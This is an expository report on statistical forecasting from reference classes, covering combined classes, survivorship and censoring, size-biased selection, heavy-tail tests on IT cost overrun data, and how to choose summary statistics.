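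Records from other kinds of projects can help estimate the risk of a project without precedent. When Sweden needed to estimate the cost of dismantling its nuclear power stations, no country had carried out such a programme. An official suggested using the cost risk of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum. People have been building those for centuries, so a decades-long task that nobody had done before was unlikely to be less risky. The government could charge the nuclear industry on that basis and adjust the payments as it learned more.

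### Listing the candidates

Someone who looks up the frequencies first can usually find a class that supports the answer they wanted. It is safer to write down three or four plausible classes before seeing their numbers, and to report all of them. If their distributions are similar, the choice of class has little effect on the prior.

Each class needs an inclusion rule clear enough that someone else could apply it and get the same list. "Large public IT projects" is too vague, whereas "every system that a council in this country approved between 2012 and 2020 with a budget above £1 million" is clear enough. The rule should use only what people knew when each project was at the same stage as the new one. If it used final cost instead of approved budget, the list would include small projects that ran far over budget but leave out those that didn't. The class would then look riskier than it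 is for a project that starts with a £1 million budget. The rule also shouldn't select for success, as "systems that councils have introduced" does by leaving out projects that were abandoned before launch.

### Combining classes that disagree

Suppose the eleventh project will be built by a supplier whose ten past projects, all for other clients, took 8, 9, 10 and so on up to 17 months. Most of the organisation's ten past projects were much shorter. A forecaster with no reason to prefer either class could combine them in two obvious ways.

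One option is to mix the distributions of the two classes. This is like tossing a coin to choose a class and then drawing a project from it at random, so the probability of any outcome is the average of its probabilities in the two classes. A 60-month project has a probability of 10% in one class and zero in the other, so its probability in the mixture is 5%.

The alternative is to average the percentiles. The forecaster averages the shortest project durations from the two lists, then the second shortest, and so on up to the longest. The table gives the results in months.

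| | Organisation | Supplier | Mixture | Averaged percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Quartiles | 2 and 6 | 10 and 15 | 3.5 and 14 | 6 and 10.5 |
| Mean | 10 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Longest | 60 | 17 | 60 | 38.5 |

A forecaster who averages only the two medians gets 8 months and loses both tails. Averaging every percentile keeps some of the tail but shrinks it, since the 60-month project becomes a 38.5-month one, a length that appears in neither record. It also narrows the interquartile range to 4.5 months, compared with 10.5 months in the mixture, even though the two classes differ sharply.

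The same thing happens in large populations. Suppose that in one class, a quarter of the projects that reach any given long duration go on to reach twice that duration, and that this class is combined in equal parts with a class that has no long projects. The mixture keeps half of the first class's extreme cases. Averaging the two classes' percentiles keeps only about a quarter, because a project in the first class has to be about twice as long to produce the same average. If half of the projects went on to reach twice the duration, the two methods would keep about the same share. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives the example of two normal distributions centred on 1 and 3. Mixing them produces two peaks, while averaging their percentiles produces a single peak between them, with thinner tails.

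Most of the evidence on which method forecasts better comes from studies that combine experts' estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, used 530 experts' estimates of 580 quantities from their own fields. Mixing the experts' distributions and taking the median gave better forecasts than combining their medians. An earlier version, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), put the improvement at 29% when all experts had equal weight. Averaged percentiles also tend to be overconfident. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports that a standard test rejected the statistical accuracy of averaged percentiles in 28 of 49 studies, compared with 3 for a method that weights experts by past performance.

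There is also a case for averaging percentiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two methods always have the same mean and that averaged percentiles always have the lower variance, and argues that this can make for better forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes mixtures as generally underconfident. If several economists forecast inflation from much the same data, part of their disagreement is individual error, and averaging it away makes sense. Rival reference classes usually disagree for a different reason. The new project may turn out like the organisation's projects or like the supplier's, and the forecaster doesn't know which. Mixing keeps both possibilities in the forecast, while averaging percentiles describes a project somewhere in between.

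The weights given to different reference classes should reflect how likely each class is to be the better guide. Merging their records gives more weight to the class with more records, so ten local projects would count for about 1% beside a thousand from a national database. Agreement between classes that share many cases is also weaker evidence than it seems.

Mixing can go wrong when the two classes provide separate evidence about the case. Take the earlier example in which 20% of all projects, but 60% of those with an outside contractor, last more than a year, and suppose that 60% of those with an inexperienced manager do too. A project with both could easily have a chance above 60%, but every mixture of the two classes gives 60%. If the two features occur independently among long projects and also among short ones, each multiplies the odds of lasting more than a year by six, and the chance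 is 90%. In the extreme case of Alfred, an equal mixture of the Scouts and the Canadians gives a 22% chance that he didn't pay, when he certainly did.

### Failures and unfinished cases

Even the right class can have misleading records if they leave out the cases that failed, a problem called *survivorship bias*. About 40% of the curriculum teams that Seymour Fox remembered never finished their textbooks, and a forecaster working from a library catalogue would miss all of those teams. If the organisation with ten finished projects had also abandoned five others, 8 of its 15 projects (53%) would have finished within a year, rather than 8 of 10 (80%).

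Researchers often have to work with whichever records people will share. Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 365 organisations for their study of uniqueness, and only 34 had suitable data and agreed to share it. The study also excluded projects that never finished. The researchers expected organisations that keep good records to be better managed than most, so their figures probably understate the risk of IT projects.

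Unfinished cases cause a related problem, called *censoring*. Suppose another organisation has started ten projects. Six finished after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 months, and four are still running after 4, 7, 12 and 20 months. The finished projects have a median of 4.5 months and none took more than 8, but two of the unfinished ones have already run longer. Leaving out unfinished projects removes long ones more often than short ones, so it distorts the tail most.

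The usual remedy is a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, which counts each unfinished project for as long as anyone has observed it. All ten projects lasted at least 2 months, and one finished then, so 9/10 went on for longer. One of the remaining nine finished at 3 months, so 8/9 of those went on, and then 7/8 went on past 4 months. The project still running at 4 months now drops out of the count, which leaves six. Continuing in this way, the estimated share of projects that last more than 8 months is

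9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 31%.

The estimated median rises from 4.5 months to 6. The method can't estimate a mean here without a further assumption, because there are no observations beyond 20 months. The method assumes that a project still running has the same prospects as any other project that has lasted as long. This makes it unsuitable for abandoned projects, since organisations tend to abandon the ones that are going badly. It is better to treat abandonment as a separate outcome with its own base rate.

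### Changed conditions

Old records may not reflect current conditions. The 219 projects in the study of uniqueness finished between 2005 and 2014, so anyone using them as a reference class today is relying on software projects more than a decade old. A simple check is to split the records by date and compare the halves. Ratios often stay accurate longer than raw amounts. For example, cost overrun as a percentage of the estimate, after removing inflation, may stay much the same while the price of a typical project doubles.

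Discarding old records can make the tail harder to estimate, because extreme cases are rare and a short recent record may contain none. If the typical case has changed but nothing suggests that disasters have become less common, a forecaster can estimate the middle of the distribution from recent cases and the tail from the whole record.

### How the case came to the forecaster

Imagine a town with ten firms. Nine have 10 employees each and one has 910, so the average firm has 100. Now stop a random employee in the street and ask how many people work at their firm. Of the town's 1,000 employees, 910 work for the large firm and 90 for the small ones, so the average answer is

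0.91 × 910 + 0.09 × 10 = 829.

Both averages are correct, but they apply to different ways of picking a company. If we pick a company at random from the register, we should expect it to have 100 employees. If we pick an employee at random, we should expect their company to have 829. The medians are even further apart, at 10 and 910. Statisticians call the second method *size-biased selection* because a company's chance of selection is proportional to its size.

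The size-biased average equals the ordinary average plus the variance divided by the ordinary average. Here the variance is 72,900, which gives 100 + 729 = 829. The gap between the two averages is small when cases are of similar size and can be very large when the population has a heavy tail. In some heavy-tailed populations the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and then the average size of a randomly chosen employee's firm is infinite.

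The time of observation can affect which cases are selected in the same way. Suppose the ten projects ran one after another, taking 100 months in total, and a consultant arrived on a random day. There would be a 60% chance that the project under way was the 60-month one. The expected total length of the project under way would be 39 months, although the average across all ten is 10. The organisation's plain list of durations is therefore a suitable prior for a project about to start, but a poor one for a project found in progress.

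A forecaster should therefore ask how the case came to their attention. If they heard about a company from someone who works there, or about a project because it was still going on, they should weight each past case by its size or length. If the records came from a survey of employees but the new case came from a company register, they should instead divide each record's weight by the size of the company. In the town, the 90 employees of small firms would then count as nine firms and the 910 employees of the large one as a single firm, which restores the average of 100. When the records and the new case were both selected by size, no correction is needed.

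Other kinds of selection are harder to correct. For instance, people ask for forecasts more often about a novel that everyone is talking about, but there is seldom a formula for how much more often. The best remedy is to look for past cases that came up in the same way, such as earlier projects reviewed at the request of a worried board.

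## Testing for a heavy tail

A forecaster with a complete list of past cases still has to find out whether a few very large ones dominate the total. Some checks take minutes in a spreadsheet, but fitting a distribution to the tail takes longer and needs far more cases.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) has a data set large enough for all of these tests. It covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Just over half of the records came from firms. The researchers approached 367 firms and 29 agreed to share data, some of them consultancies that had worked for many clients. The other records came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests. For 4,677 projects, the researchers could calculate the ratio of actual to estimated cost. The median ratio was 1.0 (on budget), the mean 1.8, the standard deviation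 8.5 and the maximum 280.

### Quick checks

The first step is to compare the mean with the median. In any exponential population the mean is 1.44 times the median. For the ten projects in the earlier example it is 2.9 times the median, and for the actual costs of the IT projects it is 16 times ($14.7 million against $0.9 million). A large gap doesn't prove that the tail is heavy. If 60% of projects take one month and the other 40% take twenty, the mean is 8.6 times the median, but no project takes more than twenty months. A heavy tail can also occur with a modest gap, as it does for the IT cost ratios, whose mean is only 1.8 times their median but whose tail turns out to be very heavy.

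The next test is how much of the total the largest cases hold, which Maleki Almani (2025), in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, calls the "quantile contribution". In a large population that follows an exponential distribution, the top 1% of cases hold about 6% of the total and the top 10% hold about a third. One IT project cost $8.7 billion, about 15% of the combined cost of the 3,835 projects with a known cost in dollars. Among the ten projects, the longest accounts for at least 60% of the total duration. If we drew ten durations from an exponential distribution with any mean, the chance of this would be 10 × 0.4⁹, or about 1 in 380. That is strong evidence against an exponential distribution, but it doesn't show which distribution to use instead, and a typing error in the longest duration would give the same result.

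The next test is to remove the largest case and recalculate, as in the earlier table for the ten projects. The mean cost of the IT projects falls from $14.7 million to $12.4 million, a large change for one case in 3,835. The largest cost ratio, 280, comes from a small workflow system that had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. Removing it lowers the mean ratio by only 0.06, but it has much more effect on the standard deviation, which depends on squared distances from the mean. That project and one with a ratio of 240 account for about 40% of the variance of all 4,677 ratios.

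The last test is to plot the fraction of cases above each value, with logarithmic scales on both axes. In a *power law*, every doubling of the value removes the same fraction of the remaining cases, so the plot is a straight line. For an exponential, the plot bends downwards more and more steeply. But a straight-looking plot is weak evidence when the sample is small. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values from each of three distributions. Only one was a power law, but all three plots looked roughly straight.

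### The tail index

The steepness of that straight line is the *tail index*, a. The probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−a), so a fraction 2^(−a) of the cases above any value in the tail also exceed twice that value. This fraction is 50% for an index of 1, as in the heavy-tailed population at the start of this report, about 41% for an index of 1.3, and 25% for an index of 2, so a lower index means a heavier tail.

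The index, a, determines whether the population's mean and variance are finite. With the same doubling bands as before, each band has 2^(−a) times as many cases as the one below it and adds 2^(1−a) times as much to the mean. These contributions shrink only if a is greater than 1, and otherwise the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared values, which quadruple from one band to the next, so it is finite only if a is greater than 2. With an index of 1.3, the mean is finite, but each band adds 81% as much to it as the band below, so a large part of the mean comes from values that few samples contain.

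Indices this low are common. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists estimates of 0.65 for the size of detected frauds in firms, about 0.8 for the intensity of solar flares and about 1 for the sizes of cities and firms. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), most models of major damage insurance losses use an index between 1 and 2. (A *Pareto distribution* is a power law that starts at some minimum value.)

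A population can have an infinite mean even if every case in it is finite. Any sample has a finite average, but that average tends to rise as the sample grows instead of settling down. Real quantities have limits, since no project can cost more money than exists. As the same paper on risk exchange points out, nobody can be sure that a real data set comes from a population with an infinite mean. An estimated index below 1 is best read as a warning that the average of past cases is a poor guide to the average of future ones.

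Some authors report the tail index, while Clauset and many others report the exponent of the probability *density*, which is always one more than the tail index. A density exponent of 2.3 means a tail index of 1.3. Anyone who mistook the 2.3 for a tail index would conclude that the variance was finite when it was infinite.

### Fitting the tail

Few populations follow a power law over their whole range, so the first step is to choose a cut-off and ignore the cases below it. With n cases at or above a cut-off c, the estimate of the tail index is

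a = n / [ln(x₁/c) + ln(x₂/c) + … + ln(xₙ/c)],

with a standard error of about a/√n. This is the Hill estimator, named after the same Bruce Hill who proposed the rule for the next case's rank. It works because the logarithms of values in a power-law tail have an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/a above the logarithm of the cut-off. As *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) explains, the logarithms therefore have a well-behaved average even when the original values have no finite mean.

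Five of the ten projects took at least 4 months. They lasted 4, 5, 6, 14 and 60 months, and the logarithms of their ratios to 4 add up to 4.59. The estimated index is 5/4.59, or 1.09, with a standard error of about 0.5. A cut-off of 3 months gives 1.16 and a cut-off of 6 gives 0.95. These ten projects are not enough to determine whether the mean is finite. Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 cases for a reliable estimate.

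One method for choosing the cut-off above which a power law applies is to try every possible value. The method fits a power law to the cases above each value, measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observed fractions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), and keeps the cut-off with the smallest gap. If the cut-off is too low, cases that don't follow the power law distort the estimate, and if it is too high, too few cases remain. In a deliberately difficult test, the method needed about 1,000 cases in the tail to locate the cut-off well.

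The estimator returns an index for any data, including data that are nothing like a power law, so the next step is to test the fit. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted curve and fits a new curve to each. The p-value is the fraction of simulated data sets that lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. A higher value means only that the power law is plausible. With 100 cases or fewer, their test usually failed to reject the power law even for data from other distributions.

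The last step is to compare the power law with each rival distribution by calculating how probable the observed data are under both. A further test shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If it isn't, the data don't favour either distribution.

An older and simpler method is to draw a histogram on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line to it. Clauset and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail index of 1.5. One version gave an index of 0.39 with a stated error of only 0.05, which wrongly implies that the mean is infinite. Their recommended method gave 1.50.

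### The tail of IT costs

Flyvbjerg and colleagues followed this procedure with their 4,677 cost ratios. The best cut-off was 2.0, so the tail consists of projects that cost more than twice their estimate. The density exponent was 2.3, which gives a tail index of 1.3. The goodness-of-fit tests gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.27, so a power law is plausible. This fit has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so the standard deviation of 8.5 is correct for these projects but would tend to grow if more were added.

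The paper reports 495 projects in the tail, or 26.5% of the observations, but 495 is 10.6% of the 4,677 observations. The count is probably right, because the standard error formula gives the paper's value of 0.058 for 495 cases. The 26.5% may be a share of the projects that went over budget. That would imply about 1,870 such projects, or 40% of the sample, close to the 41% in a later and larger version of the data.

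The fitted curve predicts that about one of the 495 projects in the tail will have a ratio above 236. Two did, at 240 and 280. The curve also implies an average ratio of 8.7 for projects in the tail, so about a tenth of the projects would account for half of the overall mean.

The standard error of 0.058 understates the uncertainty in the index because it treats the cut-off as known. The researchers resampled their data 5,000 times and chose a new cut-off each time. The density exponent then averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.20, more than three times the formula's standard error. The number of projects in the tail averaged 791, with a standard deviation of 485. Two standard deviations either side of the average exponent gives a tail index between 0.95 and 1.75, so the mean is probably finite but may not be.

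The paper nonetheless concludes that the average cost overrun for IT projects "does not exist", because cut-offs between 7.1 and 18.8 give a density exponent below 2, and so a tail index below 1. I don't think this is enough evidence. Whether a mean exists depends on the tail's behaviour at ever larger values, and the paper's analysis puts the index below 1 only for cut-offs in that range, not for larger ones. Few projects lie that far out, and with 100 cases, an estimated index near 1 has a standard error of about 0.1 even if the cut-off is known. The safer conclusion is that the mean may exist but a sample of several thousand projects estimates it badly.

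The researchers also compared the power law with a *lognormal* distribution, one whose logarithm is normal. Its tail is heavy but eventually becomes thinner than that of any power law. At its best cut-off, 10, the lognormal failed the goodness-of-fit tests, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03. In a direct comparison, the power law fitted better, with a p-value below 0.001. But this comparison used all projects with ratios above 1.0, and the power law's best cut-off was 2.0, so it doesn't show which distribution better describes the tail above 2.0.

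There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the result. Above a fixed cut-off, a lognormal with a very low log-mean and a very large log-standard deviation is almost identical to a power law. If the fitting program could choose any values for these parameters, the lognormal should fit the same projects at least about as well as the power law. A clearly better fit for the power law suggests that the program didn't try extreme enough values.

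Mixing different kinds of project can also produce a tail that looks like a power law. For example, if small projects had much more variable overruns than large ones, a combined sample could have a heavier tail than either group. The researchers split the data by budget, duration and source, and found no significant differences between the tails. This also makes it less likely that tiny budgets, like the $1,500 one, produce most of the extreme ratios. Fewer projects had suitable records of effort or schedule, but for those that did, the researchers estimated a tail index of 1.6 for effort overruns (158 projects) and 2.3 for schedule overruns (962 projects). An organisation's delays may therefore be easier to forecast than its costs.

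Like the study of uniqueness, this one leaves out cancelled projects and depends on organisations that agree to share their records, so it probably understates the risk. It also includes no projects completed after 2014.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that IT costs have a heavy tail because problems spread between connected parts of a system. They simulated projects with 300 components, in which an overrun in one component spread to every component that depended on it. A power law fitted to the resulting costs had a density exponent of 2.5 and a goodness-of-fit p-value of 0.07, which fails the 0.1 threshold that Clauset and colleagues recommend. Flyvbjerg's team had also given one component 75 connections and allowed a single component to go over budget by up to 280 times its cost. The simulation shows that connections between components can turn one overrun into a very expensive project,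 but it is weak evidence for a power law.

### Twenty-three types of project

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compares IT with 22 other types of project to find out whether IT is unusual. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) analyses the same 11,011 projects and gives figures for every type, including these eight. The counts in the last column are the second paper's percentages multiplied by the number of projects.

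| Type | Projects | Mean cost ratio | Share above 1.5 | Number above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% | 1 |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% | 208 |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% | 101 |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% | 979 |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% | 112 |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% | 107 |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% | 16 |
| Nuclear storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% | 13 |

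IT projects run more than 50% over budget less often than rail projects do, but their mean cost ratio is much higher because their worst overruns are much larger. Percival, who summarises the 2025 comparison in a newsletter, reports that IT projects more than 50% over budget had an average overrun of 453%. Those projects therefore account for about 58% of the sum of all the IT cost ratios, and the other IT projects must have come in about 12% under budget on average.

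*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* reports that IT was the only project type with a tail index of 1 or less. Percival puts the index at 0.92. That is well below the 1.3 from the 2022 study, although much of the difference may come from the choice of cut-off. In the 2022 data, a cut-off of 1.0 gave an index of 2.2. In the larger data set, 41% of IT projects went over budget and 18% did so by more than half, which corresponds to an index of about 2. An index of 0.92 can therefore only describe projects with much larger overruns. Anyone quoting a tail index should give the cut-off with it.

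Most of the other types have too few projects for a reliable index. Eleven of the 23 types have fewer than 100 projects, and only some of those projects lie in the tail. Solar power has the thinnest tail in the table, but one more project above 1.5 would have roughly doubled the share of its projects in the tail.

Combining types gives larger samples but creates another problem. Flyvbjerg and colleagues group solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as "modular natives", which builders assemble from repeated standard units. These 612 projects have a tail index of 2.63, compared with 0.97 for the other 10,399. The researchers conclude that modular projects have finite, predictable risk and that the rest have infinite risk.

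However, IT makes up just over half of the second group, and at extreme enough values, the heaviest tail in a mixture determines the tail of the whole. The index of 0.97 therefore doesn't imply that roads or bridges have an infinite mean, and the 2025 comparison put every type except IT above 1. The choice of groups also favours the theory. The four modular types have the lowest mean overruns, and the researchers classified them after noticing that modular types ranked near the top. Roads have the next lowest mean, and their mean and share above 1.5 are almost the same as those of pipelines, but the researchers put them in the other group. Modular construction may well reduce the risk of extreme overruns, but a fairer test would classify the projects before looking at their costs.

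### What small samples miss

A small sample from a heavy-tailed population will often show no sign of the tail. For example, a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail index a of 1.3, like the fitted tail of the IT projects, has a mean of a/(a − 1), or 4.33. Only about 2% of cases exceed 20, but they contribute 41% of the mean. A sample of 20 cases has a 66% chance of containing none of them.

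Samples that miss these cases average about 2.6 instead of 4.33. Nothing in such a sample shows that the cases are missing, so a forecaster who uses it will probably underestimate the mean by about 40%. Larger samples help, but part of the mean always comes from values larger than any in the sample.

| Sample size | No value above 20 (41% of the mean) | No value above 200 (20% of the mean) | No value above 2,000 (10% of the mean) |
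|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | almost never | 36% | 95% |

When the variance is finite, quadrupling the sample size halves the typical error of its average. With a tail index of 1.3, halving the error takes a sample about twenty times as large. At that index, ten times as many cases also typically produce a largest case about six times as large, so a long history without a disaster is less reassuring than it seems.

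Estimates of the average cost overrun on IT projects have changed a great deal as samples have grown. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average of 27% in 1,471 projects. The 2022 study found 80% in 4,677, and the latest figure is 73% in 5,360. A heavy tail could explain these changes, but the mix of projects may also have changed. There were already signs of a heavy tail in the 2011 sample, where one in six projects had an average overrun of 200%, so the other five in six came in slightly under budget on average.

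A forecaster with twenty cases and no extreme values should look at a wider class. If larger collections of similar projects have heavy tails, the small sample probably comes from a heavy-tailed population too.

### Power law or lognormal?

Power laws and lognormals both have heavy tails, but a lognormal always has a finite mean and variance. Telling them apart usually takes a larger number of extreme cases than a forecaster has. The forum post *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, for example, analyses estimates of how many years of healthy life 93 global health programmes save per dollar. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.11 fitted well (p = 0.79), but so did a lognormal (p = 0.96). The test could rule out a normal distribution but couldn't distinguish between these two. A commenter objected that the results didn't support the title, which seems right,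 although the post does say that the data might be lognormal.

These p-values are also somewhat too high, because the post used a standard test that treats the curve's parameters as known in advance, when they were fitted to the same 93 estimates. Clauset and colleagues avoid this problem by refitting the curve to each simulated data set.

Errors in the estimates can make the tail look heavier than it is, because a programme near the top of the list may be very effective or just overestimated. The post simulates this by drawing values from a distribution with a known index and multiplying each by a random error. With typical errors of about 50%, a true index of 1.15 produced an average estimate of 1.11. With errors of about 100%, a true index of 1.8 produced the same average, so the published figures could come from a population with a much thinner tail. Even with the smaller errors, estimates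 of the index from samples of 93 had a standard deviation of 0.27, so chance alone could move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

A power law and a lognormal often give similar results within the range of the data but very different ones beyond it. Suppose a tenth of cases exceed 10 and a hundredth exceed 59. A power law with an index of 1.3 fits both facts, and so does a lognormal with a log-mean of 0.13 and a log-standard deviation of 1.70. The table gives the value that each fraction of cases exceeds.

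| Fraction of cases | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 59 | 59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 346 | 215 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,030 | 620 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 70,000 | 3,600 |

The curves differ by at most about a tenth between the first two rows, so a forecaster who wants the value that 5% of cases exceed can use either one. The mean depends more on the choice of curve, since cases above 59 add about 2.5 to it under the power law and 1.3 under the lognormal. The estimate for the worst of many thousands of cases depends largely on which curve is used.

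Knowing how the cases arise can sometimes help in choosing a curve. A quantity that results from multiplying many independent factors tends to be lognormal, and a physical or legal limit rules out a tail that continues forever. If neither the data nor the process settles the choice, the forecaster can give each curve a probability and mix them, as with rival reference classes. In this example, the chance of a value above 3,600 is 1 in a million under the lognormal and about 1 in 21,000 under the power law. A forecaster who gives the lognormal a probability of 80% and the power law 20% would put the chance at about 1 in 100,000, ten times the lognormal's figure. The power law accounts for more than 90% of that risk.

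## Medians, quartiles and means in skewed populations

A forecaster has to decide which figures to report, whichever curve fits the tail. Many would give the median and the interquartile range. For a lognormal population, we can calculate exactly how much those figures leave out.

If we measure each case in a lognormal population as a multiple of the median, the natural logarithms of the cases have a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. In a normal distribution, a quarter of the cases lie more than 0.674 standard deviations above the mean and another quarter lie more than 0.674 below it. The quartiles of the lognormal population are therefore e^(−0.674σ) and e^(0.674σ) times the median.

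In a lognormal population, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean is higher because equal steps in the logarithm are unequal steps in the quantity itself. If the median is 1 and σ is 2, a case one standard deviation above the median on the log scale has a value of 7.4, which is 6.4 above the median. A case one standard deviation below has a value of 0.1, which is only 0.9 below the median.

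| σ | Interquartile range | Mean | Cases above the mean | Share of the total in the middle half | Share of the total in the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 to 1.40 | 1.13 | 40% | 45% | 43% |
| 1 | 0.51 to 1.96 | 1.65 | 31% | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.26 to 3.85 | 7.39 | 16% | 9% | 91% |

The median and IQR describe the first population well. In the third, the IQR contains half of the cases, but those cases account for only 9% of the total. The mean is nearly twice the upper quartile.

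The shares of the total come from weighting each case by its size, as happened in the town where a random employee named their firm. In a lognormal population, this weighting multiplies every percentile by e^(σ²). That factor is 55 when σ is 2, so the 2.3% of cases that are more than 55 times the median account for half of the total. Even the wider range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which contains 90% of the cases, leaves out most of the total, because 64% of it comes from cases above that range.

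The mean of a lognormal population exceeds the upper quartile when e^(σ²/2) > e^(0.674σ). Taking logarithms and dividing by σ gives σ/2 > 0.674, or σ greater than about 1.35. At that threshold, the upper quartile is about 6.2 times the lower one. If the ratio is larger than that in a roughly lognormal population, the mean lies above the upper quartile.

A smaller ratio is less informative, because the quartiles describe only the middle of the population. The quartiles of the ten projects are 2 and 6 months, a ratio of 3. A lognormal distribution with that ratio has a σ of 0.81. With a median of 3.5 months, its mean would be 4.9 months, but the actual mean of the projects is 10 months.

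### Gould's diagnosis

In July 1982, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer. In *The Median Isn't the Message* (1985), he describes reading at Harvard's medical library that the disease was incurable, with a median survival of eight months after discovery. He thought most people would take this to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months".

But half of the patients live longer than that, and the median doesn't show how much longer. It also doesn't imply that many die around eight months. If survival times were exponential with that median, only about 5% of patients would die during the eighth month. A quarter would live beyond 16 months and an eighth beyond two years.

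Gould reasoned that the real distribution was almost certainly skewed to the right. Survival can't be shorter than zero months, so the shorter-lived half of the patients had to fit between zero and the median of eight months, while the other half could spread out over years. The lower limit alone doesn't guarantee a skew, since every patient might have died between six and ten months. But if even one patient lived beyond 16 months, the right side would extend further from the median than the left side could. When Gould looked at the data, he found a right tail that extended for several years.

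Gould also had reasons to expect to be in the longer-lived half, and he was about to receive an experimental treatment that the patients behind the eight-month figure had not received. He lived until May 2002, almost twenty years after the diagnosis. Under the exponential distribution, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 900 million. A single survivor is weak evidence about the tail, especially when we know about him because he lived to write the essay. But the median gave him no reason to rule out a long survival.

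### Choosing a summary

The best single number to report depends on the consequences of being wrong. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for a "best" forecast is meaningless unless the person asking specifies the summary statistic they want or how they will score errors. Here is how the median and mean of the ten projects score as forecasts for a project drawn at random from the list.

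| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Median (3.5 months) | 7.8 | 332 |
| Mean (10 months) | 10.8 | 290 |

The median always has the lowest average absolute error. Raising the forecast by a month brings it a month closer to every longer project and takes it a month further from every shorter one, so the error is lowest when equal numbers of projects are longer and shorter than the forecast. Under squared error, one miss of 50 months counts as much as 2,500 misses of one month, so the longest project pulls the best forecast up from the median to the mean.

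In many decisions, an error in one direction is worse than an equal error in the other. Suppose an organisation hires staff for a fixed period, and each month it falls short costs four times as much as each month it has to spare. Adding a month wastes 1 unit if the project finishes sooner and saves 4 if it doesn't, so it is worth adding months until the chance of finishing in time reaches 80%, where 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. In general, if falling short is k times as bad as having too much, the best choice is the k/(k+1) quantile. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) scores forecasts of the 90th percentile this way, penalising each month too short nine times as heavily as each month too long.

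Scoring forecasts with the wrong measure can favor an uninformed forecaster over an expert. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset whose value was strongly skewed to the right. One forecaster knew exactly how the simulation worked and predicted the true mean each day. Another always predicted 0.05 and had a lower average absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97. When the expert reported the median instead, which was 45.5% of the mean, the expert's error fell to 0.86.

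Scoring forecasts by percentage error causes a more serious problem, because it favours low forecasts. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of the outcome, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. For the ten projects, the forecast with the smallest average percentage error is 2 months. Gneiting cites four surveys of how businesses score their forecasts, and in the three most recent, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage errors.

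The mean is the right summary for totals. The expected total of several cases is the sum of their means, whatever the shape of the distribution, but medians and other percentiles don't add up this way. The mean is also the right summary for repeated bets of a fixed size, since what matters is the total gain or loss.

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will use the forecast should report the whole distribution, so that each user can take the summary they need. For the ten projects, that might be the mean of 10 months for a staffing plan covering many projects, the median of 3.5 months for a guess about one, or a figure between 6 and 14 months for a deadline with an 80% chance of being met. If there is room for only a few numbers, the mean and a high percentile are more useful alongside the median than the lower quartile is.

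Forecasts of the average of the worst cases, such as the mean cost of the most expensive 5% of projects, are hard to compare. Gneiting proves that no scoring rule can reliably reward honest forecasts of that figure on its own. This is a reason to ask forecasters for the distribution as well.

### Budgets and reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a practical use of percentiles. As Flyvbjerg describes it, the planner finds a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For budgets, the outcome is usually the cost overrun as a percentage of the estimate. The planner chooses an acceptable risk of going over budget, finds the overrun at the matching percentile, and adds it to the estimate as an *uplift*.

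The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. The table shows the department's uplifts for three types of project, along with the average overruns that Flyvbjerg reports from the same database of infrastructure projects.

| Type | Projects behind the uplifts | Uplift for a 50% risk | Uplift for a 20% risk | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 20% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 45% |
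| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 34% |

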